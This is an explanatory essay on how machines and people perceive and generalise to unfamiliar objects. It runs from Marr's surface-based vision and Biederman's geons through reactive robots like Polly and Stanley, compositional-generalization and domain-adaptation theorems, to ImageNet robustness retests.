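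In 1976 Marr and Poggio tested a program on random-dot stereograms, which Béla Julesz had devised in 1960. Each stereogram is a pair of pictures that look like noise, but a person who views one with each eye sees a shape in depth. The program used one pair to recover a stepped structure like an upside-down wedding cake. Neither picture alone contains a recognisable outline, so the program cannot have found the depth by first identifying the object.

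Marr's conditions rely on general facts about matter, so they cover far more objects than a list of kinds does, but a few ordinary objects do not satisfy them. A blank wall may not have enough detail to match between the two cameras' images. Both cameras would record the room behind a clean glass door, so the program would calculate the depth of the room and miss the door.

### Warrington's patients

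Many vision researchers of the 1970s expected vision to start from knowledge of objects. A 1976 program by Jay Tenenbaum and Harry Barrow used the facts that desks have telephones on them and telephones are black to pick out a black blob in a picture of an office. Marr had come to doubt this approach after a lecture by Elizabeth Warrington at MIT in October 1973. Warrington was a neuropsychologist who studied patients with damage to one of the parietal lobes, towards the back of the brain.

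Patients with damage to the right side of the brain could recognise a common object from an ordinary view. They knew the name, purpose and weight of a water pail seen from the side, but vehemently denied that it could be a pail when they saw it from above. Patients with damage to the left side often had no language, and could not name an object or state its purpose. Yet they could convey that they had perceived its shape correctly, even from an unusual angle or in unusual lighting. Marr concluded that the brain stores an object's shape separately from its use, and that people can perceive the shape of an object by vision alone, even when they don't recognise it.

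The patients' cases are good evidence that people can perceive a shape without being able to name it. They are weaker evidence about new kinds of object, because the patients presumably knew pails and clarinets before their injuries and might have remembered the shapes after losing the names. Lawson and Humphreys (1999) note that healthy people are also worse at identifying objects seen end-on.

### Biederman's simple volumes

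In *Recognition-by-Components* (1987), the psychologist Irving Biederman argued that people divide an object where its outline turns sharply inwards, then match each piece to one of 36 simple volumes, which he called *geons*. Unlike Marr, he derived the parts from edges in the image, without first computing a depth map.

A geon is the volume that a flat shape sweeps out as it moves along an axis. A circle moving along a straight line sweeps out a cylinder, and if the circle shrinks as it moves, it sweeps out a cone. The flat shape can have straight or curved edges and one of three degrees of symmetry. As it moves, it can stay the same size, expand, or expand and then contract, and the axis can be straight or curved. This gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 geons. Biederman chose these contrasts because people can usually see them from almost any direction. For example, a straight edge looks straight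 from nearly everywhere, although its apparent length changes as the viewer moves.

He then calculated how many objects the geons could make:

1. There are 36 × 36 = 1,296 pairs of geons.
2. One geon can be larger than, smaller than or about equal to the other (3). It can be above, below or beside it, which he counted as 2.4 options because he thought this applied to only 80% of objects. There are two kinds of join, and each geon can be joined on a long or a short surface. This gives 3 × 2.4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 57.6 arrangements.
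3. So there are 1,296 × 57.6, or about 74,649, objects with two geons.
4. A third geon multiplies this by 36 × 57.6, which gives about 154 million objects.

Biederman generously estimated that a person knows 30,000 objects, or about one for every 5,000 of these three-part arrangements. His total for the arrangements is somewhat inflated, because a cone on top of a cylinder is also a cylinder underneath a cone, and he counted both. But even a tenth of that total would far exceed the number of new objects anyone will ever meet.

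The paper opens with a drawing of a nonsense object. Almost everyone divides it the same way and describes its parts as a block, a cylinder and a truncated cone. People also see at once that it belongs to no familiar category, though after a while they may remark that it looks a bit like a New York hot dog cart. They can therefore detect the object, describe its shape and tell that it is unfamiliar without identifying it.

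Biederman's experiments tested whether people use parts to recognise familiar objects. In one, 48 people saw line drawings for a tenth of a second each and named the objects as fast as they could. Some drawings showed only a few of an object's parts. When an object needed six or nine parts to look complete, people could still name it with almost 90% accuracy from three or four. In another set of experiments, people named simple line drawings about as quickly as full-colour photographs of the same objects.

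Biederman and his colleagues showed people drawings with parts of their lines missing. In one version, they removed the middles of lines, so a viewer could fill the gaps by continuing the lines on either side. In the other, they removed lines where two parts of the object met, so continuing the remaining lines would run one part into the next. The curve of a cup's handle, for example, appeared to continue into the rim. People usually recognised the objects in the first version if they had long enough to look. With the second version, the median error rate was 100%, and people who had already seen the intact pictures still got more than 60% wrong after looking for five seconds.

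A follow-up experiment separated the effect of missing corners from that of misleading joins. When people saw drawings with 65% of the lines removed for a tenth of a second, their error rate was 54% if the gaps were at corners and 31% if they were in the middle of lines. With three-quarters of a second to look, both error rates fell below 10%. So missing corners slowed people down, but objects became unrecognisable when the lines suggested the wrong parts.

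These results support recognition through parts, but Biederman acknowledged that none of them tested his particular list of 36 geons or even showed that the number of geons is limited. The drawings were also of familiar things, so the evidence about unfamiliar objects rests mainly on the nonsense drawing. Geons can describe a snowball, but Biederman left water, sand and snow themselves out of the theory because they have no fixed shape. He suggested that people identify them by colour and texture.

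### New objects from new viewpoints

Psychologists including Michael Tarr and Heinrich Bülthoff doubted that people recognise objects through parts that look much the same from every direction. In experiments from the early 1990s onwards, they and their colleagues taught people new objects, such as figures made of cubes or shapes like bent paper clips, from a few viewpoints. People were slower or made more mistakes when they saw the objects from other viewpoints, and they tended to do worse the further the objects were turned from the learned views. One would expect this if people remember several views of an object and compare new images with them, but it is harder to explain if they remember a single description of its parts.

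Biederman replied that bent paper clips were a poor test of his theory. They all consist of the same thin cylinders, so people can tell two of them apart only by exact angles and lengths, which change with the viewpoint. He and his colleagues found that rotating new objects impaired recognition much less when the objects differed in a more basic way, such as one having a straight part where another had a curved one, provided the same parts stayed visible. This seems a fair defence for objects like his hot dog cart, but it does not help with pairs such as an apple and a pear, which differ mainly in proportions.

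However, both sides were studying how people recognise a new object when they see it *again*. Neither denied that people could see the bent wire as a connected thing with a shape the first time. The objection therefore applies to Marr's 3-D model and Biederman's geons, but not to the 2½-D sketch.

In *Does this computational theory solve the right problem?*, Warren (2012) makes a broader criticism. He concludes that Marr's programme did not lead to a successful model of human vision, and he questions Marr's account of the goal of seeing. Engineers can still use the surface argument, because a robot can measure depth by methods that people do not use. But Warren's question about the goal also applies to robots, since a robot may not need a general description of surfaces for its task.

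### Robots without a list of obstacles

Marr himself described a much simpler visual system in the housefly, which lands when the view ahead expands fast enough. The fly probably has no representation of a surface, only a few triggers and measurements, and it sometimes wastes energy chasing a falling leaf.

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at MIT, criticised vision researchers for seeking a complete description of the world that would suit every task. A description listing boxes, bananas and which objects are above others may help a monkey reach the bananas, but it does not help the monkey tell whether they are rotten. Brooks instead built robots that stored as little as possible and kept looking. He argued that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail.

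Brooks organised his controllers in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and could work without the layers above it. His first robot, Allen, measured distances with sonar and had three layers:

1. The lowest layer treated each echo as a force pushing the robot away. The force fell with the square of the distance, so an echo from 1 m away pushed four times as hard as one from 2 m. The robot moved in the direction of the combined push, and a separate reflex stopped it if something was right in front.
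2. The middle layer chose a random direction about every ten seconds and added it to the push from the obstacles.
3. The top layer looked for distant places and headed for them, overriding the random wandering while obstacle avoidance continued to operate.

The robot Allen could sit in a room until someone approached, then move away without hitting anything. It responded appropriately to people, chairs and boxes, although its program had no category for any of them. The design depended on anything dangerous returning an echo. A flight of stairs going down would not return one, so it would look like open space, and the top layer of the program might steer the robot towards it.

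Ian Horswill, also at MIT, built a robot that used a camera instead. Horswill (1993), in *Polly*, describes a machine that gave simple tours of the seventh floor of the AI laboratory, with less than a thousand lines of code in its main program. The carpet there was plain, so Polly could treat any visible edge or texture as an obstacle. The floor was also flat, so an object standing further away would appear higher in the picture. For each column of the picture, the program found the lowest point that did not look like floor:

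RDM(x) = min{ y : the point (x, y) is not floor }

Here x is the column and y the height in the picture. The result was a rough map of how far the robot, Polly, could go in each direction. The program recalculated it 15 times a second. Polly drove at a speed proportional to the free distance ahead minus a fixed safety margin. If someone came too close, the speed became negative and the robot backed away.

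The steering system worked for hundreds of hours, and its failures followed from its two assumptions. On a shiny floor, Polly braked for reflections of the ceiling lights. It also braked for sharp shadows, and for borders between carpets until Horswill added a special rule for them. These mistakes were mostly harmless. The more worrying failure occurred in a building at Brown University, where the boundary between floor and wall was sometimes too faint for the edge detector to find. Polly could miss a plain box the colour of the carpet for the same reason. A table top on thin legs could also cause a failure, because its edge is high in the picture and would seem further away than it is.

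Recognising particular places was much less reliable. Polly identified the kitchen by comparing the view with a stored picture, and succeeded eight times out of ten going west and every time going east. But westward recognition failed completely if somebody moved the water bottles in the kitchen doorway. The obstacle detector would have handled the same bottles without difficulty, because it only had to find where the carpet stopped. Because Polly used the world as its own model and kept no memory of obstacles, it could not brake for one that had left the camera's view.

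Stanley, a driverless car from Stanford University, had to find open ground at much higher speeds. It won the 2005 Grand Challenge, a desert race organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The organisers supplied the route as 2,935 points, with a corridor between 3 and 30 m wide. Thrun explains in *Stanley* that the cars therefore did not have to plan an overall route, and that the race mainly tested whether they could find the road and avoid obstacles at speed.

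Stanley used lasers to detect sudden differences in height, whatever caused them. When the car pitched on rough ground, its measurements shifted and flat road could look like an obstacle. The Stanford Racing Team used machine learning to correct for this, and false obstacles fell from 12.6% to 0.02%, according to the team's slides (2011).

The lasers had a range of about 22 m, which gives about two seconds' warning at 25 mph but only 1.4 at 35 mph. The team considered this range enough for 25 mph, but Stanley needed to reach 35 mph to finish the race. To see further, the team used a camera and a program that learned during the drive what safe ground looked like. The program used the lasers to find a drivable patch just ahead, calculated the average and variation of its colour, and looked for similar colours in the distance. It updated these statistics continually, giving the most weight to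 recent ground, but also stored several earlier colour patterns in case the car met the same ground again.

Polly needed its designer to know about the carpet, whereas Stanley could adjust to ground that nobody had described to it. Stanley relied on the assumption that distant ground is safe if it looks like the ground nearby. This assumption would fail for a rock the colour of the surrounding dust, which the car might not detect until it came within range of the lasers. The car could also treat a harmless patch of dark tarmac as unsafe. Stanley's designers reduced the risk by using the camera only to choose the speed, not to steer.

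Stanley also depended on fresh measurements, and a robot's information about the world is not always up to date. The team traced a problem at mile 22.34 to laser data that arrived half a second late. At 35 mph, a car travels almost 8 m in that time.

### What surfaces leave out

When their assumptions hold, these methods can detect that something is present, the shape of its visible side, and the free space around it. This is enough to register an unlisted object and often to avoid it. None of the three robots had to flag or identify the object first.

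Two objects can have the same surfaces and call for different responses. An empty cardboard box and a painted concrete block may have identical 2½-D sketches, but a car could safely hit only the box. Warrington's patients with damage to the left side of the brain could perceive an object's shape but not its purpose, while those with damage to the right side knew how much a pail weighed only if they recognised it as a pail. The shape of a vase also doesn't show whether it is a cheap copy or an heirloom, which might matter to a robot that has to knock over one of two objects.

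Describing surfaces reveals even less about what someone intends to do. Polly's obstacle detector could not distinguish a visitor who wanted a tour from a chair. Horswill had to add a separate detector for people, and Polly would offer a tour and ask the visitor to answer by waving a foot.

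## What can be proved about unseen combinations of known parts

Surfaces are one kind of part that new objects share with old ones. A system that knows the parts still needs a rule for combining them into a whole object. Researchers have proved several theorems about when training examples determine that rule, and a small made-up case illustrates most of the ideas.

### A learner with two parts

Suppose every object has two parts, and the numbers a and b record which version of each part it has. A learner must predict some property f of the whole object, and the property is additive:

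f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b)

Here g and h can be any functions. A bicycle's weight works roughly like this, with a for the wheels and b for the frame. The training examples vary one part at a time:

f(0, 0) = 2, f(3, 0) = 5, f(0, 4) = 9

No example has a = 3 and b = 4 together, but the learner can work out the answer:

1. Changing a from 0 to 3 adds 5 − 2 = 3.
2. Changing b from 0 to 4 adds 9 − 2 = 7.
3. In an additive world, each change has the same effect whatever the other part is, so f(3, 4) = 2 + 3 + 7 = 12.

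The examples don't determine g and h separately, because adding 1 to every value of g and subtracting 1 from every value of h changes nothing the learner can observe. This is harmless, since the predictions also stay the same. With 100 versions of each part there are 10,000 possible objects, and 199 examples are enough to predict all of them.

Now suppose that the parts interact:

f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b) + c·a·b

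Interactions between parts matter more for whether a bicycle rolls than for its weight, because a wheel that suits one frame may jam in another. Suppose we add an interaction term, c·a·b, to f. In every training example a or b is 0, so this term is also 0, and the examples fit every value of c equally well. But f(3, 4) is now 12 + 12c, which is 24 if c = 1 and 0 if c = −1. A learner that assumes there is no interaction will be wrong by 12c, and more examples with a or b at 0 would not help. An example with a and b both nonzero would reveal c, but only if the learner already knows that the interaction has the form c·a·b.

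An object may also have a part that never appeared in training, such as a = 7. No training example involves g(7), so it could have any value, and the learner can predict it only by assuming something about g. If g is a straight line, then f(7, 0) = 9. If g grows with the square of a, then f(7, 0) is about 18.3. *Engression* (2023), a paper on prediction outside the training range, mentions an earlier method that assumes a straight line there. That assumption may be reasonable for size or speed, but kinds of object do not lie along a line that could be extended from cats and dogs to kangaroos. If the world is additive, however, the learner needs to see the new part only once. For example, if f(7, 0) is 20, then f(7, 4) must be 27.

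### From numbers to pictures

*First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2022) proves a general version of the additive result, covering sums of arbitrary functions, f(x) = Σ fᵢ(xᵢ). The paper notes that even a two-layer neural network has no guarantee of working outside its training range without some assumption about how the new inputs differ. The theorem has two further conditions. Each feature on its own must have about the same distribution in training and testing, although the combinations may differ greatly. The covariance of the features must also be "well-conditioned", which roughly means that the features are not too strongly correlated. If heavy wheels came only with heavy frames, nobody could tell how much of a bicycle's weight was due to the wheels. As *Engression* points out, the guarantee is about average performance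 on the new distribution, so a model could satisfy it and still be badly wrong about a rare combination.

In the toy case the learner was given a and b, but a camera supplies only a picture. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, studied a learner that has to discover the parts as well. It compresses each picture into a few numbers and then rebuilds the picture with an additive decoder, which draws one image for each group of numbers and adds the images together. They proved that the learner recovers the true groups, and can correctly draw every combination of part values it has seen separately, if:

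- real pictures are also sums of one image per object, and differ smoothly and uniquely with the objects' properties;
- the images depend on those properties in a sufficiently nonlinear way, since otherwise the learner could mix the properties together and still rebuild every picture;
- the training examples form one connected region, and different states of an object always give different images;
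- the learner rebuilds the training pictures perfectly.

In a test of this, the training pictures showed two balls that moved up and down, but never both in the upper half. The additive decoder could draw the missing pictures, but an ordinary decoder could not. The additive decoder scored 89.5 out of 100 for how well its learned numbers matched the true heights in the missing pictures, and the ordinary one scored 73.7.

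Additive decoders cannot represent one ball passing behind another, which seriously limits their use on images from a street camera. The theorem also does not guarantee that every new combination is possible in reality. For example, a decoder that has learned wheels and frames separately could draw a wheel in a frame that has no room for it.

*Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) allows parts to hide one another but assumes that the learner knows the composition function, the rule that combines the parts. In the toy case, the learner would know c. If c = 1, the three examples determine that f(3, 4) = 24. So interaction between parts does not prevent prediction if the learner knows how they interact.

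The theorem has two requirements for the training data, besides some smoothness conditions and a known starting point. Every value of every part must appear somewhere, and the combinations must vary enough to reveal each part fully. If one shape always covers the left side of another, no amount of data will show what that left side looks like. When all these conditions hold, a model that fits the training distribution exactly is also exactly right about new combinations.

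The researchers tested this with two networks of about the same size. Each was given a list of the properties of two coloured shapes and had to draw them. One network drew each shape separately and then overlaid the two. The other, which they called monolithic, drew the whole picture at once. In the main test, the training examples varied one shape at a time, much as in the toy case. The researchers scored the results by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

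| Network | Training data | R² on familiar combinations | R² on all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | Random combinations | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Monolithic | One shape varied at a time | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| Compositional | One shape varied at a time | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Compositional | The same, with some positions missing | 0.954 | 0.895 |

The monolithic network did well when its training included random combinations, so it had enough capacity. When training varied only one shape at a time, it fitted the training examples but did worse on the full range than a constant guess. When the researchers removed some positions of one shape from training, the compositional network failed at exactly those positions, as a learner would at a = 7. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because a version that broke the second requirement by letting shapes be transparent still worked.

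### Whether larger networks find the structure unaided

In these experiments, the network's designer had built in the division into parts. Lovelace's objection still largely applies, because the designer knew how the world was composed. It would be more impressive if an ordinary network found the parts by itself.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that scaling up standard networks and their training data sometimes lets them handle unseen combinations of known parts. They made artificial tasks by adding together a few sets of weights, called modules, from a larger stock, and trained the networks on some of the combinations. Performance on unseen combinations improved as they enlarged the networks and added training tasks, and the number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. With 16 modules taken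 three at a time, R² on unseen combinations was at least 0.95, whether they described the task in words, by examples or by a scrambled code.

They also proved that a network able to handle all combinations needs a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorising every combination would take exponentially many. The proof shows that such a network exists, but it is still unknown whether training is guaranteed to find it.

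Scale did not remove the need for coverage. Networks generally failed on tasks with a module absent from training, did noticeably worse with rare modules, and did badly when the modules fell into groups that never mixed. The additive case shows why separate groups are a problem. Suppose wheels 1 and 2 appear only with frames A and B, and wheels 3 and 4 only with frames C and D. The learner could estimate frames A and B as a kilogram too light and wheels 1 and 2 as a kilogram too heavy, and still fit every example. Its prediction for wheel 1 on frame C would then be a kilogram too high. Weighing that one bicycle would determine the weight of every other mixed pair as well.

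*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect in trained networks. When the existing evidence left a rule ambiguous, adding one linking fact raised accuracy on withheld combinations to 77.4% in the hardest of three settings and 100% in the other two. Networks that continued training without the link got 10.9% and about 3%.

In simple, mostly computer-generated images, the variety of combinations also seems to matter more than the quantity of data. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks to recognise pairs of properties, such as colour and shape. Accuracy on new pairs improved when the training pairs were more varied, but not when there were simply more pictures of the same pairs. They proved that if a network represents each pair as a sum of its two properties, seeing two combinations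 for each property value is enough for it to generalise perfectly. Large pretrained models did better than chance on new pairs but were far from perfect. Their training collections also have large gaps. LAION-400M, a set of captioned web images, lacks most pairings of a noun with an adjective, and pairings such as "melted apple" hardly occur.

The same three researchers then proved, in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026), that if a network generalises to all combinations, its internal representation must be a sum in which each property contributes a separate term, in a direction at right angles to the others. The proof covers properties with two values and assumes that a linear classifier reads them from the representation, giving the same probabilities whichever permitted training set it learned from. One permitted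 kind of training set has a single starting example plus one example for each changed property, as in the toy case. The researchers found that several widely used vision models partly have this structure, and that models with more of it did better on unseen combinations.

A network can apparently encode information by parts and still fail on new combinations of those parts. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) presents consistent evidence of such encoding, alongside a long record of these failures. For example, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" was only ever the subject often made errors when it was the object. The paper suggests that networks may fail this way because they learn the encoding only for combinations that appear in training. In language models, *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) found that restoring withheld skills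 one at a time was not enough for longer chains of reasoning. The models also needed examples of the skills working together, as one would expect if skills interact.

### A bound on the error after a shift

The results so far are about parts. A different line of theory treats the classifier as a black box and asks how much worse it can get when its inputs change. Shai Ben-David and five colleagues gave the best-known answer in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). Leaving out the terms for limited sample size, it is

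target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + joint error

The source is the training distribution and the target is the new one. *Source error* is the share of source examples that the classifier gets wrong. The *divergence* depends on how often two classifiers disagree with each other on the source and how often they disagree on the target. It is twice the largest gap between these two rates, across all pairs of classifiers the learner could have chosen. The *joint error* is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any one of those classifiers can achieve.

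The proof is short. Call the classifier h, and the one with the lowest joint error h*.

1. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree.
2. They disagree on the target at most as often as on the source, plus half the divergence.
3. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

The bound on the target error is the sum of the source error, half the divergence and the joint error. For example, if a classifier trained on daytime photographs has a source error of 2%, half the divergence is 8% and the joint error is 3%, then its error on night photographs is at most 13%.

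The toy case shows when the bound is useless. Suppose each classifier predicts whether f is above 20, and the learner can choose any value of c. The classifiers with c = 0 and c = 1 agree on every training example but disagree about f(3, 4), which is 12 for one and 24 for the other. If the target consists only of that object, half the divergence is 100%, so the bound allows an error rate of 100%.

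The bound is also no help with new classes, because Ben-David and colleagues assumed that source and target have the same labels. If 30% of the target pictures show bicycles and no available classifier has that label, every classifier is wrong on at least 30% of the target, so the joint error is at least 30% too. The bound then only reflects the missing label, and doesn't indicate whether the system registered the bicycles or could flag them. Calculating the joint error also requires labelled examples from the target, which the designer usually lacks. Wiedemer and colleagues add that it is unclear which realistic distributions are close enough to satisfy the bound's constraints.

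### Impossibility results

Even a cleverer learner can fail without these assumptions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu, Luu and Pál, 2010) considers learners that get labelled examples from the source and unlabelled ones from the target. It assumes covariate shift, which means that an input that occurs in both has the same correct label. It shows that adding either a small divergence or a small joint error alone still leaves situations in which the learner fails. Seeing the new objects without labels would not help in the toy case either, because a picture of an object with a = 3 and b = 4 does not reveal c.

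The more sweeping no-free-lunch theorem, from David Wolpert's *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), implies that all learners do equally well on inputs outside their training examples when averaged over every possible rule for labeling inputs. For a yes-or-no question about an unseen object, half the rules that fit the training data give "yes" and half give "no", so every method of guessing is right half the time.

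This theorem applies to any learner, including a person seeing a bicycle for the first time, so it does not prove that machines in particular cannot generalise, as people sometimes claim. Its average gives as much weight to worlds where a wheel's behaviour changes arbitrarily from day to day as to worlds where it stays the same. A learner therefore succeeds only if its assumptions suit the world it is in. Additivity is one such assumption, and Marr's rule that matter is cohesive is another.

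There are also impossibility results for flagging unfamiliar inputs. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when a learner trained only on familiar data can approach the best possible detector, whatever the unfamiliar data turn out to be. Perfect detection is impossible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, and they proved that overlap generally also prevents the learner from approaching the best possible detector. Suppose only dogs are familiar, and a certain blurred shape is sometimes a dog and sometimes a fox. The best detector accepts the shape if it is usually a dog and rejects it if it is usually a fox. The learner cannot determine which is true, because its training set contains only dogs and is the same in both cases.

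They found that learning can be impossible even without overlap if the range of inputs is unlimited and the available detectors are not flexible enough. But they also proved that flagging is learnable when there is one familiar class, no overlap and a finite number of possible inputs, provided the learner can draw any boundary between those inputs. A designer who can restrict what the system will encounter, for example in a warehouse, therefore has more reason for optimism than one whose system must work on any street.

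### Do machines need a perfect model?

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith claim a much broader impossibility. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) they argue that no machine will ever match human intelligence, or even the general abilities of a crow. In outline, their argument is:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
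2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. No such model is possible for a complex system, and the human neurocognitive system is complex.
4. So human-level machine intelligence is impossible.

They compare this conclusion to the impossibility of perpetual motion. They apply a similar standard to the world outside the head. For self-driving cars, they want "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof", which they think is unattainable where complex systems are involved. They think Dreyfus was right all along, but say that they argue from mathematics rather than from Heidegger's philosophy, as he did.

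William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, replied in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He objects that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that known kinds of model fail, and that they would need to rule out every other kind to prove a mathematical impossibility. He also questions their first premise, arguing that an AI system need not work the way a brain does if it can do the same things, much as two programs can sort a list by different methods.

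Rapaport's main point is that perfection may be unnecessary. People drive without an exact model of traffic, and they have accidents. He thinks the important comparison is the total number of serious accidents. A self-driving car might have some accidents that a human driver would never have and still be safer overall.

The theorems partly support what Landgrebe and Smith say about proof. No number of examples guarantees a correct answer about a new combination without an assumption about how parts combine, and there is no guarantee that the assumption holds on a real street. But none of the theorems shows that complex systems are impossible to model, or that a machine must emulate a brain. The toy learner gets f(3, 4) right without a full model, since it never determines what g and h are.

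The theorems support Rapaport on imperfect models, with some reservations. Ben-David's bound allows for errors on both source and target, so a guarantee can be useful without ensuring perfect performance. The compositional theorems are stricter. Wiedemer and colleagues require an exact fit to the training distribution, and they leave open how errors there would carry over to new combinations. Until someone works that out, designers will have to test an imperfect model on unfamiliar objects to learn how it copes with them.

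## Photo classifiers tested outside their training data

Networks trained on ImageNet have been tested on unfamiliar pictures more than almost any other AI systems. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million labelled training photographs, and a network must assign each of 50,000 test photographs to one of 1,000 categories. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups retested these networks on other pictures. Those networks are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date, but researchers still use the same test sets.

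### New photographs of familiar kinds

The mildest test uses a second set of photographs, collected in the same way as the first. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) took candidates with roughly the same upload dates from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had used. At least ten paid online workers looked at each candidate and selected it if they thought it contained a given object. The researchers then chose ten photographs per category, 10,000 in all, that workers had selected about as often as they selected the original test photographs.

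Every network was less accurate on the new set, by about 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

Chance cannot explain this, since the margin of error with 10,000 photographs is about one point. Each extra point a network scored on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new test, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. This is evidence against the suspicion that developers had spent years choosing designs that happened to suit the old test photographs, because the newest networks should then have gained little on the new photographs.

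That left some small difference between the two sets of photographs. Recht and colleagues built an easier set from the same candidates, using photographs that workers had selected 93% of the time on average, rather than 73%. Average accuracy on the easier set was 2.1 points above the original score, compared with 11.8 points below it on the earlier one. Both new sets were correctly labelled, so a network's score depends heavily on which correctly labelled photographs go into the test.

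Part of the drop may come from the matching. A selection rate based on ten or so workers is noisy, and if the candidates included more doubtful photographs than the original set, some would have been selected because their ratings happened to be too high. But people do not seem to find the new set harder. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, cite an experiment in which people scored about the same on both sets.

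### Chairs on their sides, and snow

People who post photographs online usually show objects the right way up and in their usual places. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) designed *ObjectNet* to avoid this bias. They recruited 5,982 online workers to photograph household objects at home. Software chose a room, a camera angle and a rotation at random, and used an animated box to show the worker how to position the object. The team kept 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, of which 113 were also ImageNet categories.

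On those 113 kinds, six networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than they had on ImageNet. Seven people got about 95% in a preliminary test. One of the networks, ResNet-152, gave the right label as its first guess only 29% of the time. It got 60–80% right on plungers, safety pins and drills, but under 5% on plates, pitchers and French presses.

The network's accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 15 between camera angles and 20 between rotations. When the team counted only the more favourable conditions, accuracy rose most of the way back to its ImageNet level. So the network had mostly learned what these objects look like in the poses and places in which people usually photograph them.

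Further training on ObjectNet helped less than it usually does on other collections. When Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet photographs of each shared kind, accuracy rose by 10 percentage points, to 39%. On eleven other collections of pictures, retraining with eight examples of each kind typically adds about 37 points. Even with 64 photographs of each kind, accuracy on ObjectNet reached only 50%.

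Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that many of the photographs show several objects, so a network could correctly name a cup and be marked wrong because the intended object was the plate. He tested networks on the objects in isolation and found that this recovered around 10–15% of the reported performance loss. He still agreed that the networks did very badly.

Damage to the picture itself is a different sort of covariate shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, altered ImageNet's test photographs in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths. For each type of damage they compared a network with AlexNet:

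corruption error = network's error rates, summed over the five strengths / AlexNet's error rates, summed in the same way

They then averaged the 15 results. ResNet-50, from 2015, scored 76.7%, meaning it made roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet on damaged photographs. On undamaged ones it made 55% as many, with an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. Three years of progress had therefore reduced errors by a smaller proportion on damaged photographs than on undamaged ones.

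Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage developers from adding damaged photographs to the training set, citing earlier work in which training a network on one type of blur did not enable it to cope with other types. A list of types of damage has the same weakness as a list of objects, because somebody has to think of each entry beforehand.

### How to read the plot

Researchers often draw these results as a plot with one dot per network. The horizontal position is its accuracy on the original test and the vertical position is its accuracy on the new one. For the 2019 retest the dots lie close to a line, which Recht and colleagues give as

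new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in percent. Suppose a network scores 80% on the old test. The line predicts 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on the new one. Its developer now tries two changes:

- A larger version scores 85% on the old test and 74.2% on the new one. The line predicts 74.2% for a network that scores 85%, so this version is better in general but no more robust than one would expect.
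- A version trained on more varied photographs still scores 80% on the old test, but gets 72% on the new one. It is 3.4 points above the line.

Taori and colleagues call this height above the line *effective robustness*. Someone who compared only the new scores would prefer the larger version and might credit it with robustness it does not have. The best network in the 2019 retest was only 0.4 points above the line.

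Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks under 213 conditions. Most techniques for making networks robust left them on or near the line for unaltered photographs, even when they helped with artificial noise. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections. Three networks trained this way were 1.1 to 2.1 points above the line, though another, trained on 300 million photographs, was slightly below it. Models trained on captioned web pictures, such as OpenAI's CLIP (2021), later brought a larger improvement.

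Height above the line can also be misleading. In a test on neighbouring video frames, a group of networks trained to resist deliberately deceptive changes to pictures were on average 6.7 points above the line. But the ResNet-50 networks in this group were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the difficult frames than the same network without that training. They were above the line only because their ordinary accuracy had fallen so far.

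Similar lines appear well beyond ImageNet. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and found close fits for satellite images, wildlife photographs and several other tasks. Simple older methods often lay on the same line as modern networks. Training longer, or on more examples of the same sort, moved a model along the line but not off it. The theoretical bounds on error allow much more scatter than the study found.

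Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model of how a line might arise. Each photograph has a difficulty, each network has a skill, and

probability of a correct label = Φ(skill − difficulty)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Suppose every old photograph has difficulty 0 and every new one has difficulty 0.4. A network with skill 1 then falls from 84.1% to 72.6%, and a network with skill 0.5 falls from 69.1% to 54.0%. The networks keep their order and the better one loses less, as in the real data. Recht and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and it leaves open what makes a photograph difficult for a network.

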